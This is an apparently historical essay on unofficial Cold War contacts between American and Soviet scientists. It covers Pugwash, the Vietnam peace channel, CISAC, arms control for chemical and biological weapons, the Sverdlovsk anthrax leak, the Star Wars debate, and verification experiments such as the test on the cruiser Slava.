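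In a 1996 interview excerpted in *McNamara on Pugwash Role in Vietnam* (2009), McNamara said that the channel's proposal became the San Antonio formula and "ultimately was the foundation" for the Paris peace talks of 1968. He also said that his side had been clumsy and that "maybe there was nothing in it". He misdated the San Antonio speech to March 1968, after he had left office, which makes it look like a result of the failed channel. The speech actually took place while messages were still passing through the channel.

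*Raymond Aubrac and Pugwash* (2012) quotes Nguyen Khac Huynh, a Vietnamese witness who supported Aubrac. Huynh said that PENNSYLVANIA had encouraged those in Hanoi who were working on a negotiating strategy, and that Hanoi gave its answer after Tet. Aubrac remembered Pham Van Dong saying that the attempt would have succeeded a year earlier.

The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that the channel gave McNamara an occasion to win approval for a new offer. Until August 1967, Washington had wanted at least private assurance of military restraint before it would stop the bombing. Under the new offer, it accepted that the war in the South might continue at its existing rate during talks. According to the Pentagon Papers, this was the first substantial change in the American position since February.

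The link to the Paris talks is weaker. Four other diplomatic channels were active between late 1967 and early 1968, and by February both sides seemed to prefer an Italian one. The Tet offensive then changed American politics. Hanoi had demanded a complete bombing halt, but it agreed to talks after Johnson announced a partial one on 31 March 1968. The full halt that autumn, which rested on unwritten understandings about military restraint, was closer to the 1967 formula.

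McNamara counted 58,169 Americans killed in the war, of whom 38,607, or about two-thirds, died after the end of 1967. Vietnamese losses were far larger. These deaths explain why he regretted the failure so deeply, but they are not evidence that an agreement was available.

### When official talks take over

The scientists who went to Moscow in December 1967 were partly trying to bring about official talks that would replace their own. A letter published by the National Security Archive (1967) shows that in October Doty had told McNamara that official talks on missiles probably could not start before the 1968 election, and that private technical talks might take place in the meantime. American specialists on the Soviet Union briefed the group on 5 December. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), the specialists thought the most useful result would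 be to bring Moscow into official talks.

Those talks opened in November 1969. From then on, the official delegations could exchange proposals directly, and they had instructions and secret intelligence that an unofficial group did not have. Doty's study group stopped meeting in the mid-1970s.

In 1973 the dialogue also lost its two most senior Soviet advocates. Lev Artsimovich died on 1 March and Mikhail Millionshchikov on 27 May, according to the National Security Archive's list of participants. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, Joseph Rotblat remembered Millionshchikov as "a very powerful figure", but gave the year of Millionshchikov's death as 1982.

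Pugwash kept growing. Kraft and Sachse report that it had thirty national groups by 1971 and that 223 participants from forty-seven countries attended its 1977 conference in Munich. But Evangelista titles his introductory chapter on the Brezhnev years "Success, Stagnation, and Revival". More members could not replace a few people who could reach the Soviet leadership.

### Invasions and boycotts

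The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the official arms talks by more than a year but interrupted unofficial contacts much less. About six months after the invasion, Pugwash's executive committee met in Moscow to plan a conference in the Soviet resort of Sochi. In a letter preserved in the University at Albany's *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR*, the American physicist Bernard Feld called it "a useful meeting" on the whole. The delay to the official talks may have done harm, because the United States continued testing multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) while a ban on testing would still have been fairly easy to monitor.

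Disputes over human rights caused a deeper break. In 1978 Soviet courts imprisoned the physicist Yuri Orlov, who had monitored his government's human rights record, and the activist Anatoly Shcharansky. Physicists in Berkeley organised a campaign in which thousands of scientists eventually pledged to restrict their contacts with the Soviet Union. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter cut official exchanges and asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, the treaty on offensive weapons he had signed in June 1979. In January 1980 the Soviet authorities exiled Andrei Sakharov, a weapons physicist who had become a dissident, to Gorky, a Soviet city closed to foreigners. The US National Academy of Sciences responded by suspending its joint symposia with the Soviet Academy.

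Those who favoured a boycott argued that Soviet officials valued access to Western science, so scientists could put pressure on them by withholding it. They also thought it shameful to attend joint seminars while the hosts' government held a colleague in exile. Opponents replied that a boycott would punish Soviet scientists who wanted contact with the West and had little influence over the police. They said it would also silence the people most likely to argue for restraint in Moscow. Evangelista lists the "linkage" of scientific cooperation to foreign policy and to human rights among the things that could hinder it.

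The boycott did not change Soviet policy quickly. Sakharov stayed in Gorky until December 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev let him return to Moscow, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. The protests kept Sakharov's case in public view, and worry about foreign opinion may help explain why the Soviet Academy never expelled him. The harm to arms control is equally hard to measure, because by 1980 neither government was close to a new agreement that scientists could have helped to complete.

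### An exception for arms control

In 1980, the year it suspended the symposia, the National Academy of Sciences created the Committee on International Security and Arms Control, or CISAC. Its first chairman was Marvin Goldberger, a physicist and president of the California Institute of Technology, and Doty was a member. The academy suspended ordinary scientific meetings to protest Sakharov's treatment, but it was still willing to talk to Soviet academicians about nuclear war.

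The talks began in 1981 and became regular. Unlike Pugwash, CISAC was a small standing committee of an institution that advised the American government. Its members included people who had worked on weapons and arms control for earlier administrations. They met a delegation from the Soviet Academy, so each side could report home through an established route. Soviet participants could not necessarily discuss everything their government was doing, which at the time included a secret germ-weapons programme.

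CISAC could not create the political will that both governments lacked. Brezhnev's government was fighting in Afghanistan and deploying new missiles aimed at Europe. The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, wanted to rebuild American forces before making concessions. Official talks on missiles in Europe resumed that November, and talks on long-range weapons resumed in June 1982, but neither had produced an agreement by the end of 1982.

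## 1959–1994: chemical and biological weapons

Pugwash scientists discussed chemical and biological weapons for decades, while governments agreed two treaties on them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does the same for chemical weapons. The Soviet Union signed the first treaty and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme. After anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet doctors told American scientists that the victims had caught it from infected animals and meat. Several of the Americans found this false explanation plausible.

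Perry Robinson's *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (1998) gives a detailed history of the Pugwash work. Perry Robinson, a British chemist, took part in all but the first ten years of that work. He calls his conclusions about its achievements "tentative and provisional", partly because Pugwash's rules still prevented him from disclosing who had said what.

### Practising inspection

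In August 1959, 26 people met in the village of Pugwash for the first international conference of the Cold War at which scientists from East and West discussed chemical and biological weapons. Mikhail Dubinin, a chemist with long experience of Soviet chemical-warfare work, told the meeting that about two milligrams of certain nerve agents on the skin could kill a man. In the West even the chemical identity of these agents was secret, and the US Army did not publish its own estimates for about 20 years. The participants concluded that inspection would be "incomparably more difficult" for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones. A laboratory that makes vaccines uses much the same equipment as one that makes germ weapons.

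Four years later, during a conference at Dubrovnik, a few biologists talked on the beach about whether inspection might work after all. Matthew Meselson of Harvard had just visited an agency in Paris that checked for biological weapons in several West European countries. Its small teams visited laboratories and examined production records and research trends. The biologists proposed trying the method in a few Eastern, Western and non-aligned European countries. In 1964 Pugwash set up a study group on biological warfare, whose leading figure was Martin Kaplan, an American microbiologist at the World Health Organization.

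The group had met seven times by 1969, with 64 participants from 16 countries. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which the Swedish parliament funded, took over the group's projects in late 1966 and sponsored trial inspections in different parts of Europe. SIPRI also wrote a six-volume study of chemical and biological warfare and, from late 1968, sent draft chapters to the official negotiators in Geneva.

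A second Pugwash group, on chemical weapons, held 25 meetings between 1974 and 1992, with 312 participants from 38 countries. It organised trial visits to industrial sites in West Germany in 1977, the United States in 1978, Sweden in 1979, Switzerland in 1982 and East Germany in 1987. Chemical companies learned from planning these visits what a treaty would require of them, and the negotiators later encouraged governments to run their own trial inspections. The group kept meeting when official contacts failed. In April 1982, Pugwash reported that it had just held a workshop in Geneva while American and Soviet talks on chemical weapons were at a standstill.

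### What the negotiators took up

Perry Robinson asks whether the 1972 convention would have come about without the contacts between Pugwash scientists and two officials, Henry Kissinger and the British minister Fred Mulley. In May 1967, at Pugwash meetings in the Czechoslovak town of Mariánské Lázně, Meselson introduced Kissinger to serious thinking about controlling germ weapons. Perry Robinson considers Kissinger the main influence on President Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons in 1969. But the episode is better evidence of Meselson's influence than of Pugwash's, because he and Kissinger were colleagues at Harvard and could have had the same conversation there. Meselson had also studied the subject for the US arms control agency in 1963.

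Mulley wanted to ban germ weapons before chemical weapons. The United States was using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam and had not ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Supporters of the British plan hoped a country that had joined a germ-weapons treaty would find it harder to stay outside the protocol. Ministers had heard about SIPRI's trial inspections before they proposed the plan. SIPRI then publicly opposed it, because it thought a treaty on germ weapons alone would condone chemical warfare.

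The scientists' trial inspections of laboratories had little effect on the 1972 treaty. By early 1971 the negotiating governments were deciding against any serious verification, and the treaty has essentially none. It gave inspectors no right to go to Sverdlovsk when people began dying there.

The link with the 1993 convention is stronger. That treaty's inspectors can enter private factories. One Pugwash project concerned thiodiglycol, a textile-industry chemical that Iraq had been buying to make mustard gas. The group and SIPRI studied how much of it the world normally produced and consumed, so that negotiators could compare ways of detecting its diversion to weapons. According to Perry Robinson, this study affected the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. He says the chemical industry might have joined the negotiations without Pugwash, though probably more slowly and with more friction.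 By 1992 officials from the national negotiating teams outnumbered the group's traditional participants. Ideas could therefore pass easily to governments, but it is hard to tell which ones the officials had brought with them.

### The programme behind the treaty

The Soviet germ-weapons programme included a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences promoted the programme, above all Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the academy. A *Wall Street Journal* series at the time, recounted in ConvergenceRI's *Averting biological warfare*, alleged that he was directing research on military uses of genetics at three laboratories.

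American scientists also went to Ovchinnikov's institute in Moscow to discuss the control of germ weapons. CISAC, the US National Academy of Sciences' arms control committee, had raised the subject with the Soviet Academy in June 1985. It then formed a separate group under Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist and president of Rockefeller University. The group met its Soviet counterparts at the institute in October 1986, while Ovchinnikov was abroad.

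Most of the Soviet participants were prominent civilian scientists. According to minutes kept by the National Academy of Sciences (1986), they told the Americans that they had come together as a delegation for the first time and had received briefings on the treaty and on Sverdlovsk only to prepare for the meeting. Several invited the Americans to visit their laboratories. Shvedkov, a political scientist, said he did not think anyone was violating the convention. Lisov, from the Ministry of Defence, did not speak. The Soviet government could use such a meeting to reassure the Americans without asking the scientists to lie, because most of them had little experience of biological weapons.

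### Tainted meat

Anthrax is a bacterial disease mainly of grazing animals. People can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores, and a weapon would release a cloud of spores. Early in 1980 the Western press reported an anthrax epidemic in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people, 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. American agencies concluded that spores had escaped from a military laboratory there. Soviet journals reported that people had eaten meat from infected animals or handled the animals. Meselson recalls in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that he began working on the question in a small group at the CIA.

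Meselson had asked in vain for independent scientists to visit Sverdlovsk. When he renewed the request in 1986, Soviet officials invited him to Moscow instead, and in August four doctors briefed him for three days. Two of them, Vladimir Nikiforov and Olga Yampolskaya, spoke to Lederberg's group that October, and Nikiforov showed slides of the autopsies. In 1988 two of the four gave the Soviet account in the United States. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and said 64 of the intestinal patients had died.

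In a private memorandum of 12 October 1986, now in the Meselson Archive, Lederberg wrote that he had "very little doubt" that the doctors were describing their own experience of intestinal anthrax. He thought it would be "extremely imprudent" for the United States to keep citing the epidemic as a treaty violation. But he did not conclude that the military laboratory was harmless, and he suggested asking Moscow to allow some form of inspection there. He also proposed interviews with local doctors, survivors and victims' families.

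Meselson was more cautious. After the 1988 meetings, he and three American colleagues thought the doctors' case was plausible but needed more evidence from autopsies and on how the disease had spread.

Lederberg's memorandum also records several weaknesses in the story. The two doctors had treated patients but had no detailed case records and knew little about the pattern of cases outside the hospital. Yampolskaya had first heard the epidemiology two months earlier, at Meselson's briefing, and the epidemiologist who presented it had since died. Nikiforov could not explain why so few of the people who had presumably eaten the meat fell ill. In 1980 the *New York Times* had quoted émigrés who placed Kashino in the path of the spores, but Nikiforov had never heard of it. Meselson later obtained veterinary reports of anthrax in sheep from three farms there.

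### A laboratory in Leningrad

Lederberg's group met its Soviet counterparts again in Washington in May 1988. According to minutes by the National Academy of Sciences (1988), the Soviet scientists toured part of the US Army's infectious disease laboratory and rejected claims in their own press that the Pentagon had created AIDS. In London in April 1989, the two sides sorted disease agents by how dangerous they were, as a basis for limiting how much of each a laboratory could hold. That October a Soviet colonel, K. Rayevskiy, complained that the proposed limits were too loose and would allow 500 tons of anthrax.

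The next day the Americans visited the Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad. Its director said they were its first foreign visitors, that the institute did no classified work, and that it manufactured nothing. The visitors saw a 1.5-litre cell-culture system. According to the National Academy of Sciences minutes (1989), a Soviet official told them that approval had come at the last minute and had gone up to the chief of the General Staff.

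The director may well have described his own institute accurately. That same month Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a different institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and began to reveal the secret programme. Internal Soviet documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that even then the leadership rebuffed British and American protests and debated how to cover up the programme.

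CISAC refused to issue joint statements with the Soviet group or to disclose publicly what its members had discussed. This prevented Moscow from using the talks to obtain a public endorsement. It also prevented outside experts from checking what the Soviet doctors had said, although Lederberg's group urged the doctors to publish a full account.

### A map of the dead

In 1990 doctors in Sverdlovsk began to question the meat story in the Russian press. Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, ordered an inquiry in late 1991. In April 1992 he banned work on germ weapons. An *Izvestiya* headline, listed in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*, included the words "work was under way and we were deceived". In May a newspaper quoted Yeltsin as saying the KGB had admitted that military work caused the epidemic, but he gave no details.

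Meselson's team visited the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team reconstructed the epidemic. Local medical officials said that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the team used gravestones, hospital lists, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and a list of 68 dead that the government had compiled to compensate families. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews about where the patients had been before they fell ill. The team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

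The team knew where 66 of the 77 patients, living and dead, had lived and worked. They mapped where each of the 66 had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, which ran from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, to the southern edge of the city. Three more patients lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

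Five reservists helped to establish the date. They lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended daytime classes at an army base in the strip from Monday 2 April. The first patient fell ill on 4 April. Airport weather records showed that on 2 April the wind blew along the strip, away from Compound 19, from early morning until evening. For the rest of April, fewer than 2 per cent of reports showed wind from that direction. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat would not have caused illness in both people and livestock along the path of the wind.

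A leak could explain two features of the epidemic that had seemed to count against it. First, new cases appeared for almost six weeks, although earlier estimates, based on very little data, put the incubation period at two to six days. In experiments, however, some monkeys had fallen ill about 90 days after inhaling spores. Second, the cases were not heavily concentrated around Compound 19. As a cloud drifts, it widens, giving each person a smaller dose but reaching more people. The team calculated that between 300 metres and three kilometres from the source, the dose at the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40, but the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of four.

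The release may have been tiny. About 2 per cent of the 450 daytime workers in one factory building, 2.8 kilometres downwind, caught anthrax. The team extrapolated from monkey experiments to estimate that nine spores per person could kill that proportion. A release of about four billion spores, weighing a few milligrams, would have been enough. Other assumptions about how spores infect people implied a release 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

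The Russian pathologists who performed the autopsies had already concluded that the dead had inhaled the spores. The paper did not establish why the spores escaped. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told the American television programme Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

### How the error lasted

Lederberg may have been right that the doctors were honest. Yampolskaya seems to have been sincere, since she later co-authored the paper that disproved the story she had helped to present. Nikiforov's beliefs are less clear. He told Lederberg that the autopsies had not shown him the lung damage typical of inhaled anthrax. Lederberg's mistake was to treat honest testimony about patients as good evidence of how they had become infected. The KGB had taken the records that could have shown this, and Soviet officials kept foreign scientists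 out of the city. American seismologists, by contrast, were by then taking their own measurements at a Soviet nuclear test site.

The American scientists also had grounds to distrust their own government. Washington had accused the Soviet Union's allies of spreading a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, but Meselson, Guillemin and Perry Robinson argued in 1987 that the evidence had been discredited. The yellow rain dispute may have made the American scientists slower to believe the accusation about Sverdlovsk, although American agencies had been right since 1980 that the spores came from the military laboratory.

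For several years, influential American scientists gave too much credence to a false story, but the harm was probably limited. The American and British governments protested to Moscow about the programme after Pasechnik's defection, so the scientists' reassurance did not stop them from acting on better evidence.

Contacts made in these talks later helped Meselson correct the error. Alexei Yablokov, a biologist in the 1988 Soviet delegation, had become Yeltsin's adviser on ecology and health by 1992 and wrote letters of introduction for the team. Alexis Shelokov and Alexander Langmuir, who attended the 1988 meeting on the American side, co-wrote the 1994 paper. Even Pyotr Burgasov, the former deputy health minister who had helped present the meat story in 1986, supplied documents on the livestock deaths.

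However, none of the scientists in the talks could have arranged the investigation while the old government kept the city closed. The team also depended on people outside the talks: the pathologists, the local university that invited the team, and the families who remembered where the dead had been that week. Nobody interviewed the residents of Compound 19. Western inspectors had still not been inside the compound when Frontline covered the case a few years later.

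## 1983–1991: Star Wars, cruise missiles and warheads

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, explored lasers, particle beams and other weapons, many of them in orbit, that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The programme put the ABM Treaty at risk because the treaty banned even the testing of space-based defences.

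Soviet scientists answered within three weeks, in an appeal to the world's scientists on 9 April. They wrote that an effective defence against nuclear weapons was practically impossible. They added that an imperfect one would suit an attacker best, as American scientists had argued to them in the 1960s. Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, and Frank von Hippel, its chairman, replied on 18 April that they wanted the treaty "strengthened rather than weakened". The Federation printed both texts in May.

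On 19 May Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists to work on arms control with foreign colleagues. His deputies included Roald Sagdeev, who ran the academy's Space Research Institute, and Andrei Kokoshin, a military historian. The April letter predates the committee, although *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) and *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) both credit the committee with it. In the 2013 article, von Hippel also recalled the letter arriving "a few months" after Reagan's speech. The academy's president then wrote to the Federation of American Scientists expressing his government's full support for the treaty, so the correspondence had official backing from an early stage.

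### Moscow and Tbilisi, November 1983

Four members of the Federation of American Scientists flew to Moscow that November and went on to Tbilisi for two days of talks with the committee. Stone published his diary of the trip in the federation's *FAS Visit to Moscow initiates Star Wars Dialogue* (1983). He was surprised to learn that the committee had decided, after some internal debate, to produce studies instead of declarations.

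The hosts were still interested in publicity. Soon after the talks began, Stone realised they were going out live on the radio, and he had to object twice before anyone turned the recording off. Velikhov was also limited in what he could discuss. When John Pike, the federation's space specialist, asked exactly what a Soviet moratorium on anti-satellite tests covered, Velikhov said such questions were "beyond the Academy", and the Americans went home without an answer. The Americans also raised the exile of Andrei Sakharov, and after a while Anatoly Gromyko, the foreign minister's son, walked out.

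In the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter* (1984), von Hippel said he thought the committee's leaders were serious and that it would be wrong to dismiss the group as another propaganda vehicle. But the Soviet Union had nothing like *Aviation Week*, the American trade magazine in which both sides could read about American weapons, so the two groups discussed American weapons in much more detail than Soviet ones. He warned that this tacitly supported Moscow's claim that it only ever responded to American deployments.

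### Velikhov and Gorbachev

The Americans hoped that Velikhov was influential but did not know. In December 1984 the party's Central Committee invited him to accompany Mikhail Gorbachev on a visit to Britain. Gorbachev became Soviet leader the following March, and Velikhov became one of his close advisers. Von Hippel wrote in 2013 that Velikhov was in Gorbachev's circle in 1983 and 1984, but according to the 2026 article, the two became close after the British trip. If the later date is right, the committee finished its first study of SDI before Velikhov, its chairman, was close to Gorbachev.

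Velikhov could take an American's suggestion directly to Gorbachev, whereas in the 1960s a persuaded Soviet scientist still had to find an official who could reach Brezhnev or Kosygin. In the interview *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), von Hippel recalled walking into Velikhov's office in April 1986 and hearing, "Got any ideas?" Velikhov could also ask Gorbachev for permission to show foreigners places that the Soviet military preferred to keep closed, and that year he helped bring American seismometers to a Soviet nuclear test site.

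### Should Moscow build its own?

A group under Sagdeev and Kokoshin worked out what a space-based defence would require. It thought the United States could develop a prototype with a five-megawatt laser and a four-metre mirror within eight to ten years. But to destroy 1,000 missiles in 100 seconds, the stations would need 60-megawatt lasers and 15-metre mirrors. A beam's intensity on a distant target rises with the laser's power and with the square of the mirror's width, so these beams would be about 170 times as intense as the prototype's. The fuel needed would rise from 45 tonnes to at least 700. The group estimated that one layer of such a system, with at least 50 stations in orbit, would cost roughly $400 billion.

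Some warheads would still get through. If a defence had three layers and each stopped 90 per cent of what reached it, one warhead in a thousand would pass all three (0.1³). An attack by 1,000 missiles with ten warheads each would therefore land ten warheads.

The group estimated that effective countermeasures would cost 1 or 2 per cent as much as the defence, or $4 billion to $8 billion against one layer. Possible countermeasures included protecting missiles with heat-absorbing material, spinning them so that a laser could not heat one spot for long, shortening the time their engines burned, adding decoys, and attacking the orbiting stations. The committee urged this "asymmetric response" in a 1984 report.

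Richard Garwin, an American physicist and longtime critic of missile defence, had helped the Soviet scientists understand these weaknesses. He pointed out how vulnerable the huge laser stations would be, and how hard it would be to tell warheads from lightweight decoys in space, where there is no air to slow a balloon more than a heavy warhead. Von Hippel says Garwin played a key role, but the Soviet scientists also had their own grounds for doubt. Velikhov was an expert on high-power lasers, and the Soviet Union had abandoned a laser programme for missile defence in 1978 because it did not work well enough.

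Soviet documents studied by the arms control researcher Podvig in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* show that failure. Many come from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Central Committee's secretary for the defence industry. They complicate the participants' story. An official commission, which Velikhov also chaired, concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000, but the defence industry pressed ahead. On 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took power, his government approved two large research programmes to match SDI, one mainly for ground-based defences and one for space weapons. Many of the projects were old, and the government did not commit to deploying them.

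Eight weeks later *Time* published an interview in which Gorbachev called missile defence "sheer fantasy". Von Hippel attributes this to advice from Velikhov and Sagdeev, and writes that most of the programmes Gorbachev had "inherited" ended over the next two years. But Gorbachev's own government had just expanded them.

The Soviet Union shifted to countermeasures after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Gorbachev offered deep cuts in offensive weapons but Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days after the summit ended, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry for ways to defeat an American missile defence. The government approved their plans in mid-1987. Podvig thinks that these plans, most of which used proven technology, gave the leaders the confidence to pursue arms cuts. The scientists had made the general case for countermeasures about three years earlier, but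 it seems to have had more influence once the weapons builders had turned it into specific projects.

### Separating arms cuts from SDI

In February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, a key adviser, urged Gorbachev in a memo to stop making nuclear disarmament depend on SDI. Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had let return from exile the previous December, gave the same advice that month at a scientists' forum in Moscow. He said that SDI would collapse and that the Soviet Union should accept deep cuts if Reagan would agree to them.

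Stone and von Hippel had visited Sakharov at his flat shortly before the forum. Stone said that Moscow should ignore SDI and take the opportunity for cuts, and Sakharov replied that he was already planning to say so. The KGB had bugged the flat, and its head sent Gorbachev a transcript. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined passages in it, mostly facts about the balance of forces. This is unusually direct evidence that an unofficial conversation reached a leader, although nobody knows whether the transcript changed Gorbachev's mind.

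A few weeks later Gorbachev dropped the link for one set of negotiations. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all 2,611 of their land-based nuclear missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

*The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) calls the story that Sakharov freed Moscow from its fear of SDI "mythology". The Soviet government kept SDI tied to START, the talks on long-range weapons, until 1989. Gorbachev had also begun to doubt that SDI was such a threat before Sakharov returned. In March 1986 he asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" Westwick attributes the delay largely to internal politics, since Gorbachev had more freedom to act only after he cleared out the Defence Ministry in 1987 and reshaped the Politburo in 1988.

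Westwick also found that Soviet officials feared SDI as an offensive weapon. A laser in orbit might strike targets on the ground with almost no warning, and countermeasures such as spinning missiles and decoys would not protect a command centre from it. The Committee of Soviet Scientists had covered this danger in a chapter of its 1984 report, so the scientists who argued that the defence would be easy to beat also gave the government a reason to worry about SDI.

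American scientists had a chance to ease this fear. The State Department asked CISAC, the US National Academy of Sciences' arms control committee, about weapons that could strike the ground from space. In March 1986 Garwin and two colleagues reported that such weapons were feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones. Secretary of State George Shultz had suggested negotiating limits on them while keeping SDI, but the physicists saw no reason to pursue this. At Reykjavik Reagan similarly told Gorbachev that ballistic missiles were faster and more reliable. The physics was sound, but Gorbachev had already written to Reagan that neither side could rely on "assurances of good intentions".

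### A radar and some lasers

In its booklet *Soviet Military Power 1985*, the Pentagon pictured two sites as evidence that Moscow had a huge missile defence programme of its own. One was a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that they could not guide interceptors over its territory. The other was a laser installation at the Sary Shagan test site in Kazakhstan.

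Soviet officials and specialists had denied any violation. At the 1983 meetings a Soviet disarmament expert told Stone's group that the radar was no longer an issue because Moscow had explained it to the State Department. Stone called this "a cute debating point". In July 1985 Gorbachev wrote to a group of American scientists that his country "unswervingly observes" the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Urge U.S. to Affirm ABM Treaty* (1985).

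In 1987 Velikhov invited Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, to bring a delegation to the radar at Krasnoyarsk. The delegation, which included three members of the House of Representatives and two journalists, saw that the radar was not hardened against nearby nuclear explosions. The spacing of its receivers also implied a wavelength too long for directing a defence against incoming missiles. It was an early-warning radar, but the Pentagon was right that it violated the treaty, which did not allow one at that location.

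The Soviet government offered to dismantle the radar in 1988, a year after the visit, and admitted the violation in 1989. The two *Physics Today* articles give different dates because von Hippel's 2013 article describes the offer, while the 2026 article describes the admission and the start of demolition, which it also dates to 1989.

In 1987 Velikhov had also proposed opening Sary Shagan, but he got permission only in 1989. Cochran, von Hippel and the other visitors found a set of ruby lasers with a total output of about 100 watts and a carbon dioxide laser of 20 kilowatts. The United States was then testing a laser of about a megawatt, at least 50 times as powerful. The operators said they had been unable to detect a reflection even from a satellite fitted with a special reflector. One of the American weapons experts who later saw the visitors' photographs called the equipment "toys".

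The visit disproved the claim about that installation but could not show what the Soviet Union was doing elsewhere. In May 1987 the Soviet Union had launched Skif-DM, an 80-ton test craft for a laser weapon in space. Officials had cancelled its weapon-related experiments, probably because these would have undermined Gorbachev's campaign against space weapons, and a guidance fault sent the craft into the Pacific. *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* (1989), a policy paper published four months after the Sary Shagan tour, argued that Soviet work on strategic defence long predated Reagan's speech. Podvig's documents support that general point, though Moscow had stopped work on the Skif laser craft by the time the paper appeared.

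### Finding a warhead at sea

American nuclear cruise missiles on ships could reach Moscow from the waters around Europe, so the Soviet Union wanted START to limit them. The United States objected that inspectors could not tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one without examining it too closely.

Velikhov's access to Gorbachev did some harm. The director of an academy institute claimed he could detect warheads from kilometres away, by the effect of their radiation on air drifting downwind. Velikhov passed this on to Gorbachev without checking it, and Gorbachev announced that Soviet scientists had solved the problem. Sagdeev thought the idea was nonsense and proposed that the Committee of Soviet Scientists and the Federation of American Scientists study what detectors could do, as part of a joint project on warheads that the two groups set up in 1987.

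Cochran then proposed a public demonstration, and Velikhov got Gorbachev's consent. On 5 July 1989 American and Soviet scientists boarded the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea off Yalta. The crew had left one nuclear-armed cruise missile in a launch tube and opened the hatch to show the visitors its tip.

The teams tested two methods:

- The NRDC group and a Soviet group measured gamma rays from above the launch tube. The American detector, a germanium crystal cooled with liquid nitrogen, recorded the energies given off by particular kinds of uranium and plutonium. It had to stay there for tens of minutes.
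- Physicists from Moscow's Kurchatov Institute strapped a neutron counter to a helicopter and flew it past the ship. Plutonium-240, a minor ingredient of the warhead, gives off neutrons as its atoms split spontaneously. The counter detected them at up to 70 metres. At 30 metres, the signal stood eight standard deviations above the background, far too strong to be chance.

The gamma-ray method revealed more than an inspector needed to know. Yulii Khariton, the head of the oldest Soviet weapons laboratory, had protested that American designers could work out the warhead's design. He was right to worry, because designers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory later calculated the gamma rays that various designs would emit and found one that matched fairly well. The helicopter method was less intrusive. The Kurchatov physicists told von Hippel that they had already used it on American warships.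 When he doubted that the US Navy would let them so close, they showed him photographs of American sailors waving.

The participants' accounts differ on the order of the 1989 tour. In the 2019 interview, von Hippel put the *Slava* last, after Sary Shagan and a plutonium-production city in the Urals. In the 2026 article, he and his colleagues write that both site visits came after the experiment on the *Slava*. The article is probably more reliable because Cochran, who organised the American side, co-wrote it.

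The experiment supported the Soviet claim that inspectors could detect nuclear missiles, at least in launchers on deck. The United States still kept these missiles out of START, which the two countries signed in July 1991. In a separate political commitment in June 1990, each side agreed to deploy no more than 880 nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles and to exchange figures every year. In the autumn of 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow that August, Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush ordered the missiles off their ships and submarines. They were worried about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up, and the helicopter's ability to detect the missiles had little to do with their decision.

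### Taking warheads apart

The INF Treaty required the two countries to destroy missiles but not the warheads on them. At a Senate hearing in 1988, an official said that checking a warhead's destruction would mean revealing its design. The joint study group disagreed, and in *Reversing the Arms Race* (1990), edited by von Hippel and Sagdeev, it proposed a way to verify dismantlement without revealing the design.

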